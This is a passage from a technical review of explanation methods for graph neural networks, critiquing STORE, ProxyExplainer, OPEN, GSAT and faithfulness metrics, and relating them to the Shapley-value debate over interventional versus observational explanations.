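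Chen and colleagues interpret the wider range as a sign that the surrogate focuses better on the explanatory structure. The wider range does show that the surrogate's predictions on such graphs are more trustworthy than the target model's, but it is less clear whether this improves the ranking of edges. In the earlier example with the score $z=2m+b-2.5$, changing the constant from 2.5 to 1.5 would correct the prediction for a faded background but leave the AUC-ROC at 1. The random scheme could help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues don't report a heat map for it. If its surrogates were also accurate over a wide range, their poor explanations would show that accuracy on faded graphs is not enough for good explanations.

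### Labels, cost and scope

STORE fits the surrogate to the dataset's labels rather than the target model's outputs. The two nearly coincide when the target model is accurate, but the original GCNs classified only 78.7% of MUTAG's training graphs correctly. On about a fifth of those graphs, STORE therefore trains the surrogate to predict the opposite class from the target model. If the target model wrongly classified a molecule as harmless, for example, the explanation would come from a network that has learned to classify it as mutagenic.

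Using $f(G)$ as the training target, as is usual when training a student network from a teacher, would avoid this and remove the need for labels, though not for training graphs. In the published method, the target model's outputs appear only in the first explainer's loss, and every later explainer is trained to match the surrogate's predictions. Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and agreement tests to show that the surrogate remains faithful to the target model.

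The procedure takes several times as much computation as ordinary explanation. Three rounds with PGExplainer require four explainer trainings instead of one, plus three network trainings on twice the usual number of graphs. After that, explaining a new graph still takes a single pass. GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each graph, and STORE needs explanations of the whole training set in every round. With 10,000 training molecules, three rounds therefore require 30,000 optimisations before the first test molecule can be explained.

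Each explainer also needs its own surrogates, because the reweighted graphs depend on that explainer's rankings. The GCN comparison in the STORE paper covers five explainers, five datasets, ten seeds and three rounds, which implies 750 retrained networks. Unlike an ordinary explainer, STORE requires labelled training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Chen and colleagues tested only graph classification, as did Fang and colleagues. Node classification would need a different design, because the training nodes usually all belong to one large graph. An edge that explains one node's label may be irrelevant to its neighbour's, so a single set of edge weights can't be right for both. Extracting each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph would solve this, but it would copy the same edges into many graphs.

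## Whether a repaired explanation still describes the original model

Chen and colleagues use a proof and a comparison on test graphs to argue that STORE's surrogate relies on the same parts of a graph as the target model. Another objection applies to every repair, including those that leave the target model unchanged. An odd prediction for an odd graph is part of the model's behavior, so a method that smooths it away may describe the data or some other model instead.

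### Odd predictions as the model's own behaviour

A trained network assigns a prediction to every graph, including fragments, and nothing in the network distinguishes genuine predictions from artefacts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this point about text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, although they go on to argue for a repair. In their view, when deleting words lowers a model's confidence, the deletion is unambiguously the cause. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but then "we would be talking about a different model".

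On this view, an explanation that looks wrong may be accurate. For example, the classifier that rejects a bare cycle for having too few edges does depend on the number of edges. An explainer that always completed the graph first would highlight the cycle and hide this dependence.

The repaired explanations on MUTAG may not describe the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original GCN exploits background structure and that retraining taught the surrogate to focus on the explanation edges. If so, the two networks rely on different parts of the graph, and PGExplainer's AUC-ROC rose after retraining at least partly because it was explaining a different model. An auditor checking whether the deployed network had learned real chemistry would then be reassured by explanations of the surrogate, which is not the network in use.

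*GInX-Eval* (2023) distinguishes phenomenon-focused explanations, which should match a human-defined ground truth, from model-focused explanations, which should contain whatever contributes most to the prediction. *RAW-Explainer* explicitly adopts the first goal and looks for graph patterns that support the true label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues for the second, because a model may have learned patterns that differ from human labels. Much of the work on the mismatch between training graphs and explained graphs doesn't choose between the two goals.

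### The earlier debate over Shapley values

Researchers had already argued about this for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Computing the expected output when only some features are known requires filling in the others. The observational approach draws them from their distribution given the known features, so the inputs stay realistic. The interventional approach draws them without regard to the known features, which breaks correlations and can produce inputs that never occur.

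Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional approach with a small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other, and the model simply outputs the first:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference of 1/2 must be divided between the two features. The interventional approach gives all of it to $x_1$. The observational approach gives 1/4 to each feature because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, even though the model does not use $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features relate to each other in the world, and that an explanation should describe those causes.

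Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the observational approach. They mainly argue that it gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on the data, whereas an interventional explanation can differ between them. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but the observational values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues see this as protection against a developer who hides a bias by making the model use correlated features instead.

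The same property is a weakness for anyone who wants to know how a particular model works, because it makes such models indistinguishable. Frye and colleagues also show that as $f$ approaches the true label probabilities, the observational value of a set of known features $x_S$ approaches $P(y\mid x_S)$, which does not depend on the model. They checked this by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The observational values for one fixed random forest matched those from retraining a separate forest on every subset of the ten.

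Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational feature rankings depends on the use. In one experiment, simulated loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by changing their highest-ranked features to average values. Applicants who followed interventional rankings lowered their risk much more, because observational rankings spread credit to features that the model ignored. In another experiment, the label was a sum of 40 causal genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and observational rankings recovered more of the causal genes. A sparse model picks one gene from a correlated group, but a biologist wants to see the whole group. They add that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

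For graphs, the STORE paper's definition of sufficiency and ProxyExplainer's estimate are both observational, because they average over realistic graphs that contain the explanation subgraph. MixupExplainer is closer to the interventional approach, because it draws the second graph independently of the first. Its critics call this independence assumption unrealistic, but Janzing and colleagues consider independent sampling the right way to test a model.

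### Predictions on real graphs

The reply to this objection is that users ask about predictions on real graphs. A chemist who asks why a network classified nitrobenzene as mutagenic is not interested in what the network predicts for two bonds among disconnected atoms. For the chemist, two networks that agree on every possible molecule and differ only on such fragments are interchangeable.

Hase and colleagues make this reply more precise. They argue that people expect an explanation to show how a model learned to treat features as evidence. Suppose a network learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an explainer then replaces the word with a mask token. The network never saw that token in training, so its response depends largely on its initial weights and the training settings. An explanation built on that response contains information that nobody wanted. Hase and colleagues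 call this social misalignment, a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A lone nitro group poses much the same problem as the mask token.

PGExplainer's results vary widely across GCNs trained from different seeds, which fits this account. The variation also fits the simpler account that these GCNs rely on different structure in whole graphs.

Unusual inputs can distort an explanation even when the model handles them sensibly. In another experiment by Frye and colleagues, normal data points had 20 features that all agreed, apart from noise, and outliers had five features that disagreed with the rest. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. The interventional approach failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise, and in two-thirds with the most noise. It failed because combining features from different data points creates new outliers.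 The model was arguably right to flag these, but its outputs on them revealed little about the outlier being explained.

None of this justifies explaining a second network instead of the original. Hase and colleagues criticise an earlier method for using a separate evaluation model, because such a model may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the model that does the task. They instead train the task model itself on altered inputs, adding to each training batch a copy of every text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

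Retraining also made sufficient explanations harder to find. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found small sets of words that left the ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. On the retrained models, the sets found by the same search left confidence 15.4 points lower than the full text did. Many of the word sets may therefore have seemed sufficient for the ordinary models only because those models were unfamiliar with such input.

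The equivalent for STORE would be to deploy the surrogate, with little or no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues report test accuracies for the original and surrogate GCNs of 93.4% and 92.6% on BA-2motifs, 77.1% and 78.6% on MUTAG, and 75.0% and 75.2% on Fluoride-Carbonyl. The explanation would then describe the network in use, so the objection that it describes a different model would no longer apply. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in service or a decision it has already made.

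### Proposition 4.1

For those cases, STORE needs an argument that the two networks share their explanations. Proposition 4.1 in the STORE paper supplies one, using a theorem by Zheng and colleagues which shows that accurate classifiers on explainable tasks are themselves explainable. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For a task with two classes, the proposition assumes the following:

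- Uniqueness: an explanation function $\Psi^*$, within a size budget $s$, leaves at most $\kappa$ of information about the label unaccounted for, and any other valid function agrees with it on almost every graph.
- Stability: if a graph $g'$ contains $\Psi^*(g)$, then $\Psi^*(g')=\Psi^*(g)$.
- Accuracy: the target model $f^{(0)}$ and the final surrogate $f^{(L)}$ have error rates of at most $\epsilon^*+\delta_0$ and $\epsilon^*+\delta_L$.

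It concludes that $\Psi^*$ explains both models. The information about each model's predictions that $\Psi^*$ does not account for, $\eta_i$, approaches zero as $\delta_i$, $\epsilon^*$ and $\kappa$ approach zero.

Chen and colleagues motivate stability by saying that irrelevant additions to a graph should not change its explanation, but their formal condition does not require the additions to be irrelevant. If the condition covered every graph, all explanations would be empty, because every graph contains the empty graph, whose explanation is empty. The condition can therefore only refer to graphs that occur in the data, and even then BA-2motifs violates it. Joining two non-adjacent nodes of a five-node ring produces the house, so every house contains a ring. Stability would then make the ring the explanation for a house, even though the ring is the motif of the opposite class.

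The accuracy condition is also far from met. In Fluoride-Carbonyl a fixed rule determines the label, so the Bayes error is 0, and the GCN's accuracy of 75.0% gives $\delta_0=0.25$. Even with every other term in the proof's formula set to zero, the guarantee is

$$\eta=h(\tau)+\tau,\qquad \tau=\delta_0/2=0.125,\qquad \eta\approx 0.67\ \text{bits}$$

where $h$ is again the binary entropy function. Out of a maximum of 1 bit, this permits most of the prediction to depend on something other than the explanation. For BA-2motifs the same calculation gives about 0.24 bits. The proof also restricts $\delta$ to values between 0 and $9\epsilon^*-e_{max}$, where $e_{max}$ is a bound on an error rate and so can't be negative. With a Bayes error of 0, no value of $\delta$ qualifies, so the theorem as printed doesn't cover these two datasets at all.

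The last step of the proof also has a gap. Uniqueness concerns functions that explain the true label, but the proof applies it to functions that explain a model's predictions. If a model predicts the label well in a different way, uniqueness doesn't cover its explanation.

### Two motifs that always occur together

A surrogate can agree with the target model on every prediction and still have different faithful explanations. In one simple dataset, every graph is a random tree with extra shapes attached. Graphs in class 1 have both a triangle and a square, and graphs in class 0 have a five-node ring. The target model distinguishes the classes using only triangles and rings, while the surrogate uses only squares and rings. Both classify every graph correctly, but for a graph in class 1, the faithful explanation is the triangle for the target and the square for the surrogate, which have no edges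 in common.

If the size budget allows either shape, the task has two valid explanations, so the uniqueness assumption fails and the proposition doesn't apply. The proposition therefore leaves out tasks with redundant evidence, where a surrogate could differ from its target without anyone noticing.

A tighter edge budget makes the example worse. With equally many graphs in each class, an average of four edges per explanation is just enough for the triangle (three edges) and the ring (five), but not for the square and the ring. The explanation is now unique, it is stable on the graphs that occur, and both networks are perfectly accurate. (Flipping a few labels at random would make the Bayes error positive, as the proof requires, without changing what either network does.) By the proposition, the triangle is then the explanation for both networks. The surrogate does output class 1 whenever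 a graph from the dataset contains a triangle, but deleting the square would change its output, while deleting the triangle would not.

So even a valid proof would establish only that both models' predictions correlate with the same subgraph, not that both models use it.

STORE's reweighting could keep the surrogate relying on the triangle, but only if the first explainer already ranks the triangle above the square. Whether the surrogate predicts in the same way as the target therefore depends on explanations that STORE assumes are unreliable.

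### How far the two networks agree

Chen and colleagues compared the predictions of the original and surrogate GCNs on unweighted test graphs. They also calculated the agreement expected if the two models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, which on MUTAG is $0.771\times0.786+0.229\times0.214=0.655$. Chance-corrected agreement is the excess of observed agreement over this baseline, divided by the largest possible excess. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical predictions. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures.

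| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two GCNs | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Expected with independent errors | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Target model's errors that the surrogate repeats | about 57% | about 54% | about 65% |

The surrogate is related to the target model but is far from a copy. The two networks predict different classes for about one in five MUTAG molecules, and in those cases the surrogate's explanation is for a prediction that the target model did not make. A user can detect these cases by running both networks, and could discard the explanation when the predictions differ.

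Independence is also a lenient baseline, because any two GCNs trained on the same data will share errors on graphs that are hard for every network. It would be more useful to compare the target model with an ordinary GCN trained from another seed. If those also agree on about 80% of MUTAG molecules, the surrogate is no closer to its target than a separately trained network is. Chen and colleagues trained ten GCNs per dataset, so they had the models for this comparison, but they don't report it. Even near-perfect agreement would not show that an explanation of the surrogate describes the target. The two census networks of Frye and colleagues agreed on 98.5% of the data, although one had almost stopped using the input for sex.

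Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the top-ranked edges from the original explainer with those from the surrogate's explainer. The average overlap was 89.7% on BA-2motifs, 76.8% on MUTAG and 84.4% on Fluoride-Carbonyl. They don't state how many edges they took, which determines the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of half the edges overlap by 50% on average, and two random selections of 90% overlap by 90%. If they used the 50% cut-off of STORE's final round, the chance-corrected overlaps would be about 0.79, 0.54 and 0.69. If they took 90% of the edges, all three overlaps would be no better than chance.

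On MUTAG, the average overlap of 76.8% probably combines explanations that match closely with others that differ substantially. Chen and colleagues also report the intersection of the two edge sets divided by their union, which is 72.6%. If every molecule had an overlap of 76.8%, this ratio would be only 62%. The higher ratio would arise if, for instance, about two-thirds of the molecules had identical explanations and the others shared only 30% of their edges. The variation could be between molecules or between random seeds.

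Comparing against the original explanations is also a problem because they come from soft masks on the target model, which STORE is meant to correct. High overlap could mean that the surrogate is faithful, or that retraining preserved the original mistakes. Gradients at the unaltered graph would be a better basis for comparison because they don't require fractional weights. Chen and colleagues compute these gradients for both GCNs and find that the highlighted structures look highly consistent, but they show only pictures of selected graphs. A correlation between the two sets of gradients over the whole test set would be more convincing.

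### The same question for proxy graphs

ProxyExplainer keeps the target model, but Chen and colleagues use it to estimate $P(Y\mid G')$, the probability of the label given the candidate subgraph $G'$. This probability describes the data rather than the model.

In the two-motif dataset, suppose the explainer wrongly selects the square for the target model that uses triangles. Every realistic graph with a square also has a triangle, so a perfect generator has to add one. The target model then predicts class 1, and the square gets as low a loss as the triangle would. This is the error in Janzing and colleagues' example. It results from the generator meeting its constraints, unlike the leak in which the generator copies label information from the complement.

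Running the target model on the square alone might expose the mistake, because the square contains no triangle. MixupExplainer might also expose it if it removes the triangle from the second graph. Both methods use graphs that never occur in the data. The two motifs always occur together in realistic graphs, so a method that relies only on predictions can't tell which one the model uses unless it runs the model on a graph that has one without the other. Methods that also use gradients or the network's internal vectors might be able to tell. PGExplainer and ProxyExplainer use those vectors, but their losses don't reward finding the motif that the model used.

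Any repair is limited because moving the explainer's graphs closer to the training data makes the model's predictions more reliable but also removes the contrasts that distinguish one correlated structure from another. A small alteration, such as deleting only the triangle from a graph, is a reasonable compromise, though it still takes the graph out of the training distribution.

### A test with a planted shortcut

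An experiment could settle much of this for particular methods. Researchers would start with a dataset that has a known motif and attach a second shape, the shortcut, to nearly all training graphs of one class. They would train several dozen target models from different seeds, then establish what each one relies on by testing it on full-sized, unweighted graphs that contain one shape without the other. Some models will probably rely on the shortcut and others on the motif. If they all rely on the same one, making the shortcut larger or less consistent should produce a mixture.

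The next step is to explain each model on ordinary graphs that contain both shapes, and record which shape gets the higher edge weights. A method that is faithful to the model will highlight the shortcut for the models that rely on it and the motif for the others. If the method reflects the data instead, its explanations will be much the same for every model, even if its AUC-ROC against the motif is high. With 20 models split evenly between the two shapes, guessing which shape each model relies on would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so the experiment doesn't need to be large.

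For STORE, the surrogates should be trained once on the data with the shortcut and once on clean data. Because STORE fits its surrogates to labels, a surrogate trained on clean data gets no training signal for the shortcut, and its explanation could omit the shortcut even if the target model depends on it entirely. The comparison should also include ordinary PGExplainer. If it identified the shortcut more often than the repaired versions did, the repairs would be removing evidence about the model along with the noise. The STORE paper reports no test of this kind.

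## Test graphs from a new population and models built to explain themselves

A shortcut does the most harm under population shift, because a structure that correlated with the label in the training data may not correlate with it in the new graphs.

### A ring on a ladder

Suppose nearly every house in the training data is attached to a ladder-shaped graph and nearly every five-node ring is attached to a tree. The target model has learned only to tell ladders from trees, which is enough to classify this population almost perfectly. When given a ring attached to a ladder, it predicts "house".

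A faithful explanation of that prediction marks the ladder. Suppose the graph has 5 ring edges, 13 ladder edges and 1 edge that joins the two shapes. Ground-truth agreement treats the ring as the right answer, so it compares each ring edge with the 14 other edges, which makes 70 pairs. If every ladder edge ranks above every ring edge, the ring edge can rank higher in at most 5 pairs, and the AUC-ROC is at most about 0.07. An explainer that marked the ring would score 1, but it would suggest that the model had mistaken the ring for a house. A developer who believed this might just add more rings to the training data, when the model needs training graphs with rings on ladders and houses on trees.

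Population shift can also make the explainer's task easier. For example, a ring attached to a ladder is a whole, unweighted graph whose motif (the ring) and background (the ladder) indicate different classes. With enough such graphs, a user could check whether the model's predictions match the motif's class or the background's without running the model on fragments.

Spurious-Motif, a benchmark of this kind, has three classes, each with its own motif, and in the training data the rest of the graph also correlates with the class. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, trained ordinary GINs on it. At the strongest correlation they tested, the GINs classified 38.6% of test graphs correctly, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. PGExplainer's explanations of these GINs nevertheless had an AUC-ROC of 0.723 against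 the motif. On MUTAG, where the models were about 90% accurate, PGExplainer's explanations had an AUC-ROC of only 0.609.

An explainer can therefore rank the motif highly even when the model seldom uses it successfully. The GINs may detect the motif but give more weight to the background, in which case a faithful explanation would include both. The AUC-ROC doesn't distinguish this case from an unfaithful explanation.

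### Explaining a model across several populations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed MixupExplainer, argue in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that explainers should also be faithful outside the training distribution, though some researchers hold that faithfulness within it is enough. They argue that new populations are common in practice and that developers need explanations of wrong predictions to improve a model. They also claim that repairs which make explanations more like the training data make explainers worse on new populations.

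Their method, OPEN, tries to learn how the model behaves across several populations, which it infers from the training graphs:

1. Summarise the structure of each training graph as a vector and sort the vectors into clusters. Each cluster stands for an "environment", a population with its own typical structure.
2. Separate the part of each graph that is typical of its environment from the rest. For edges, OPEN deletes some at random and measures how far the graph moves from the centre of its cluster.
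3. Train a variational auto-encoder to turn node vectors into versions that don't depend on the environment. OPEN also swaps in vectors from other environments to imitate unfamiliar graphs.
4. Train a generator that gives each node and edge a probability of belonging to the explanation, and draw subgraphs from it.
5. Run the target model on each subgraph, and make the subgraph more probable if the predicted class matches the original prediction and less probable if not.

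The main loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{G_{exp}} s(G_{exp})\,\log P(G_{exp})$$

where $P(G_{exp})$ is the product of the probabilities of the subgraph's nodes and edges, and $s$ is 1 if the predictions match and −1 if they don't. The subgraphs contain whole edges, so OPEN avoids weight shift. But the target model still receives a bare subgraph, so structural shift remains.

OPEN's auto-encoder starts from node vectors that the target model computes. Most people would call these vectors internal to the model, although Zhang and colleagues present OPEN as needing no access to the model's internals.

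A more serious concern is that the first two steps use only the data. In the ladder example, OPEN would probably treat the ladder as part of the environment, and one of its regularisation terms carries that division into the vectors the generator uses. This could make the shortcut harder to expose, although the main loss would still favour the ladder.

The experiments with OPEN used two datasets. The task in Cora is to predict the topic of a scientific paper in a citation network, and the task in Motif is to predict which motif a synthetic graph contains. Both datasets include test graphs from new populations. The table gives results for two of the Cora tests, one where the new papers differ from the training papers in their number of links and one where they differ in their words. Fid- here is the share of cases in which the predicted class changes when the model receives only the explanation,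 so lower is better.

| Explainer | Fid-, new degrees | Edges kept | Fid-, new words | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.501 | 24% | 0.588 | 20% |
| MixupExplainer | 0.528 | 21% | 0.624 | 17% |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.556 | 23% | 0.627 | 17% |
| OPEN | 0.332 | 21% | 0.267 | 36% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.140 | 23% | 0.123 | 18% |

On graphs with new degrees, OPEN clearly improves on PGExplainer while keeping slightly fewer edges. On graphs with new words, it keeps almost twice as many edges as PGExplainer, so part of its advantage may come from the extra edges. The two repaired methods do slightly worse than PGExplainer, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But both repairs train the explainer on completed graphs, while this score is computed on bare subgraphs, which puts them at a disadvantage on any population.

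GNNExplainer had better Fid- and Fid+ than OPEN in all eight tests across the two datasets, though on Motif it often kept far more edges. Zhang and colleagues list it under "ideal performance for reference", because it fits each graph separately and has no learned scoring network that could fail on unfamiliar graphs. On Cora, GNNExplainer took 25 seconds per 100 explanations in both the new-degree and new-word tests, while OPEN took 7 and 28 seconds respectively. These results give little reason to prefer OPEN when there is time to optimise each explanation separately.

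OPEN also did poorly on Motif when the backgrounds were new: removing its explanation changed the predicted class in only 1.1% of cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shift in both the background and the motif, which their causal model doesn't cover.

Without the division into environments, Fid- on Motif rose from 0.234 to 0.650. But they ran this comparison on graphs from the training population, so it doesn't show that the division helps on graphs from a new population. They also concede that they can't verify whether OPEN has captured the model's complete decision logic. They could have partly checked this on Motif by recording whether the explanations of misclassified graphs mark the background, but they report only fidelity scores and explanation sizes.

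### Training the explanation into the model

Miao, Liu and Li propose Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), a model that must choose its explanation before predicting and so needs no separate explainer. It randomly drops edges from its training graphs, so incomplete graphs are part of its training distribution.

Like PGExplainer, GSAT computes a probability $p_{ij}$ for each edge from the vectors of its two nodes and samples the edge accordingly. It then predicts the label from the resulting graph. The same network does both jobs, apart from its last layers. Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the following information penalty:

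$$\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{r}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-r}\Big]$$

The penalty is zero for an edge with $p_{ij}=r$, and Miao and colleagues set $r$ to 0.7 by default. The penalty is $\log(1/0.7)=0.36$ for an edge that is certain to be kept and $\log(1/0.3)=1.20$ for one that is certain to be dropped. Training therefore moves $p_{ij}$ to 0.7 for an irrelevant edge.

At that value, only 49% of draws would keep both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in nitrobenzene. If the prediction depends on them, GSAT can keep both in every draw, with a penalty of $0.71\beta$. The explanation consists of the edges whose probability approaches 1.

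Unlike the size penalties of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, this penalty doesn't push the graph towards a small fragment. If most edges are kept with probability 0.7, a typical draw keeps about 22 of a MUTAG molecule's 31 edges.

Miao and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the true explanation is an optimal choice. They start from the graph information bottleneck and rewrite its objective as a constant minus

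$$(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y\mid G_{exp})+\beta\,I(G;G_{exp}\mid Y)$$

Neither term can be negative, so a subgraph is optimal if it makes both zero. The first term is zero if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label, and the second is zero if the label determines the subgraph. An imperfect shortcut meets neither condition.

But a shortcut that never fails in training passes them, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The theorem doesn't cover MUTAG because you can't tell from the label "mutagenic" whether a molecule contains NO₂ or NH₂.

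GSAT's edge rankings matched the ground truth closely, with an AUC-ROC of 0.987 on BA-2motifs and 0.996 on MUTAG (standard deviation below 0.01 over ten seeds on both). If GSAT is the model in use, its explanation describes the network that makes the prediction. However, GSAT can't explain an existing model without changing it. Miao and colleagues offer a version that starts from a trained network, but it fine-tunes that network.

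### Overfitting as a rival diagnosis

Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers fail because they search for a subgraph only after the model has been trained without any limit on information, which makes the result depend heavily on whichever model the search starts from.

Networks trained from ten different seeds were about 100% accurate on BA-2motifs and 90% accurate on MUTAG. Yet across these networks, PGExplainer's AUC-ROC on MUTAG had a mean of 0.609 and a standard deviation of 0.171.

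On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, while their losses were still high, but the explanations got worse as training continued and the losses fell. Miao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the explainer learns to select features that identify the labels of its training graphs but have no general connection with them. Stopping early would help, but a user who doesn't already know the motifs can't tell when to stop.

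This account overlaps with the mismatch. Miao and colleagues themselves use the mismatch to explain GNNExplainer's persistently high loss on BA-2motifs.

The mismatch could also explain the decline on MUTAG. If the model gives the right class for the wrong fragments, an explainer that gets better at finding such fragments will have a lower loss but worse explanations. Losses on graphs held out from the explainer's training would help to distinguish this from overfitting. With overfitting, the held-out loss should stop falling or rise as the explanations get worse, whereas with the mismatch it could keep falling. The published curves show training losses, so they don't distinguish the two. GSAT's good results don't either, because joint training removes the fixed model.

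### How closely the prediction follows the explanation

A high AUC-ROC for a self-explaining model shows that it marks the right edges, but not that its prediction depends on them. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) measure this dependence in two ways in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. Sufficiency is how little the prediction changes when the rest of the graph changes, and necessity is how much it changes when the explanation changes. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and use the harmonic mean as their faithfulness score.

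Both measurements require a choice of altered graphs, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose an explanation has perfect sufficiency on one set of altered graphs, but some graph outside the set contains the same explanation and gets a very different prediction. A second metric that uses only that graph would give the explanation the worst possible score. A bank that had to certify its explanations could therefore choose a favourable metric and not disclose which one it used.

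Azzolin and colleagues show the effect with GSAT and two networks designed for population shift, LECI and CIGA. They altered graphs from a synthetic dataset called Motif2 by replacing each graph's complement with one from another graph and removing random edges. CIGA had the lowest sufficiency of the three on graphs from the training population (0.65) and the highest on graphs from a new population (0.85), though its lead over LECI (0.83) is well within the noise.

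Some necessity scores also stay the same when an explanation is padded with irrelevant edges. Suppose an explanation contains the two bonds of a nitro group and some irrelevant edges, and a metric deletes each edge in the explanation with probability 0.3. At least one nitro bond is then deleted in 51% of draws, however many irrelevant edges there are. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. With three deletions, an explanation of 4 edges always loses at least one nitro bond, while an explanation of 12 edges does so only 45% of the time, so the padded explanation scores worse.

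Perfect faithfulness isn't a useful goal for some ordinary networks. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective networks, which give different outputs to different graphs. If an explanation omits a single edge, deleting that edge changes the output, so the explanation isn't perfectly sufficient. The only perfectly sufficient explanation is the whole graph or, for node classification, the part within the node's message-passing range. This is true whatever the network has learned, so the explanation is uninformative.

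The result depends on counting every change in the predicted probability, even one from 0.9500 to 0.9501. It also assumes that the network is injective all the way to that probability, which real networks may not be. Azzolin and colleagues accept that a smaller explanation can be "faithful enough", but someone then has to decide how much change to tolerate.

Self-explaining models can avoid this result because their classifier is meant to receive only the explanation, but in practice it also receives background information. A background edge with a weight of 0.7 still carries messages, and the final pooling step often includes background nodes. Some classifiers also reuse node vectors from the part of the network that scores the edges, and those vectors contain information about the whole graph.

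GSAT's faithfulness score was 0.61 on Motif2 and 0.27 on BBBP, a set of molecules. Pooling only over the explanation raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.33. Forcing background weights to exactly zero should block the leak more thoroughly, but GSAT then failed to train properly. Its accuracy on Motif2 fell from 92% to 53%, and its faithfulness score fell to 0.24. Another self-explaining model, RAGE, trained properly with exact zeros, and its score on BBBP rose from 0.33 to 0.46.

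### Finding the motif without relying on it

Networks for population shift are designed to extract the invariant subgraph, the part of the graph that determines the label in every population, and to predict from that alone. Researchers usually judge them by how well they extract it, but Azzolin and colleagues prove that even perfect extraction doesn't guarantee an invariant prediction. If the prediction still responds to some change in the complement, the rest of the graph, it can change from one population to another, because the complement differs between populations. For the prediction to be invariant, the explanation must therefore be correct and also sufficient, meaning that changes in the complement don't affect the prediction.

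They also bound how much the average probability of the correct label can differ between the old population and the new one:

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{old}[f(G)_Y]-\mathbb E_{new}[f(G)_Y]\Big|\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[k_1\lambda_{topo}+k_2\lambda_{feat}+\lambda_{suff}\big]$$

The first two terms measure how far the extracted subgraph's edges and node features differ from the invariant ones, and $\lambda_{suff}$ measures how much the prediction responds to the complement. All three add the values from both populations. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how quickly the network's output can change with its input. The proof replaces each graph's extracted subgraph with the invariant one and adds up the resulting changes. If the constants are large, the bound permits almost any difference.

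Across three models and three datasets, the gap between populations tended to be smaller when the combined score for invariance and faithfulness was higher (correlation −0.83). Because the score combines the two, this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. It does suggest that explanations could be scored by how well they support predictions in new populations.

Miao and colleagues' results on Spurious-Motif fit the theorem, though they don't make this connection themselves. The table compares GSAT trained from scratch with GSAT fine-tuned from an ordinary GIN.

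| Correlation between background and class | From scratch: AUC-ROC | From scratch: accuracy | Fine-tuned: AUC-ROC | Fine-tuned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.785 | 52.7% | 0.856 | 46.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.741 | 49.1% | 0.856 | 41.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.720 | 44.2% | 0.836 | 39.7% |

The fine-tuned version marks the motif better at every level but classifies fewer graphs correctly. At the two higher levels, its accuracy is within about 2 points of the ordinary GIN's. Its predictions may still depend on the background, to which its explanation gives little weight, but a classifier that is poor at telling the motifs apart would produce the same pattern. Replacing the backgrounds while keeping the motifs would distinguish these two possible causes.

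### Feeding an explanation back to the model

If an explanation contains everything the model relied on, feeding it back to the model should produce the same explanation. Earlier work found that self-explaining networks often fail this check. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to message passing. On the second pass, the surrounding edges carry the weights from the first explanation, which changes the node vectors that the network uses to score each edge. Self-explaining networks therefore still have the mismatch between input graphs that they were meant to avoid.

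On BA-2motifs, most of the edges whose scores changed lay outside the motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a signal that marks some edges as important or unimportant wherever they occur, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings.

To test this, they used a model with an adjustable size penalty and compared the change in each edge's score with the average change among its neighbours. Under a weak penalty, the two changes were more strongly correlated for background edges than for motif edges. As the penalty grew, motif edges became more sensitive too, and under the strongest penalty their correlation could exceed that of background edges. By then, accuracy had fallen from above 95% to 81%.

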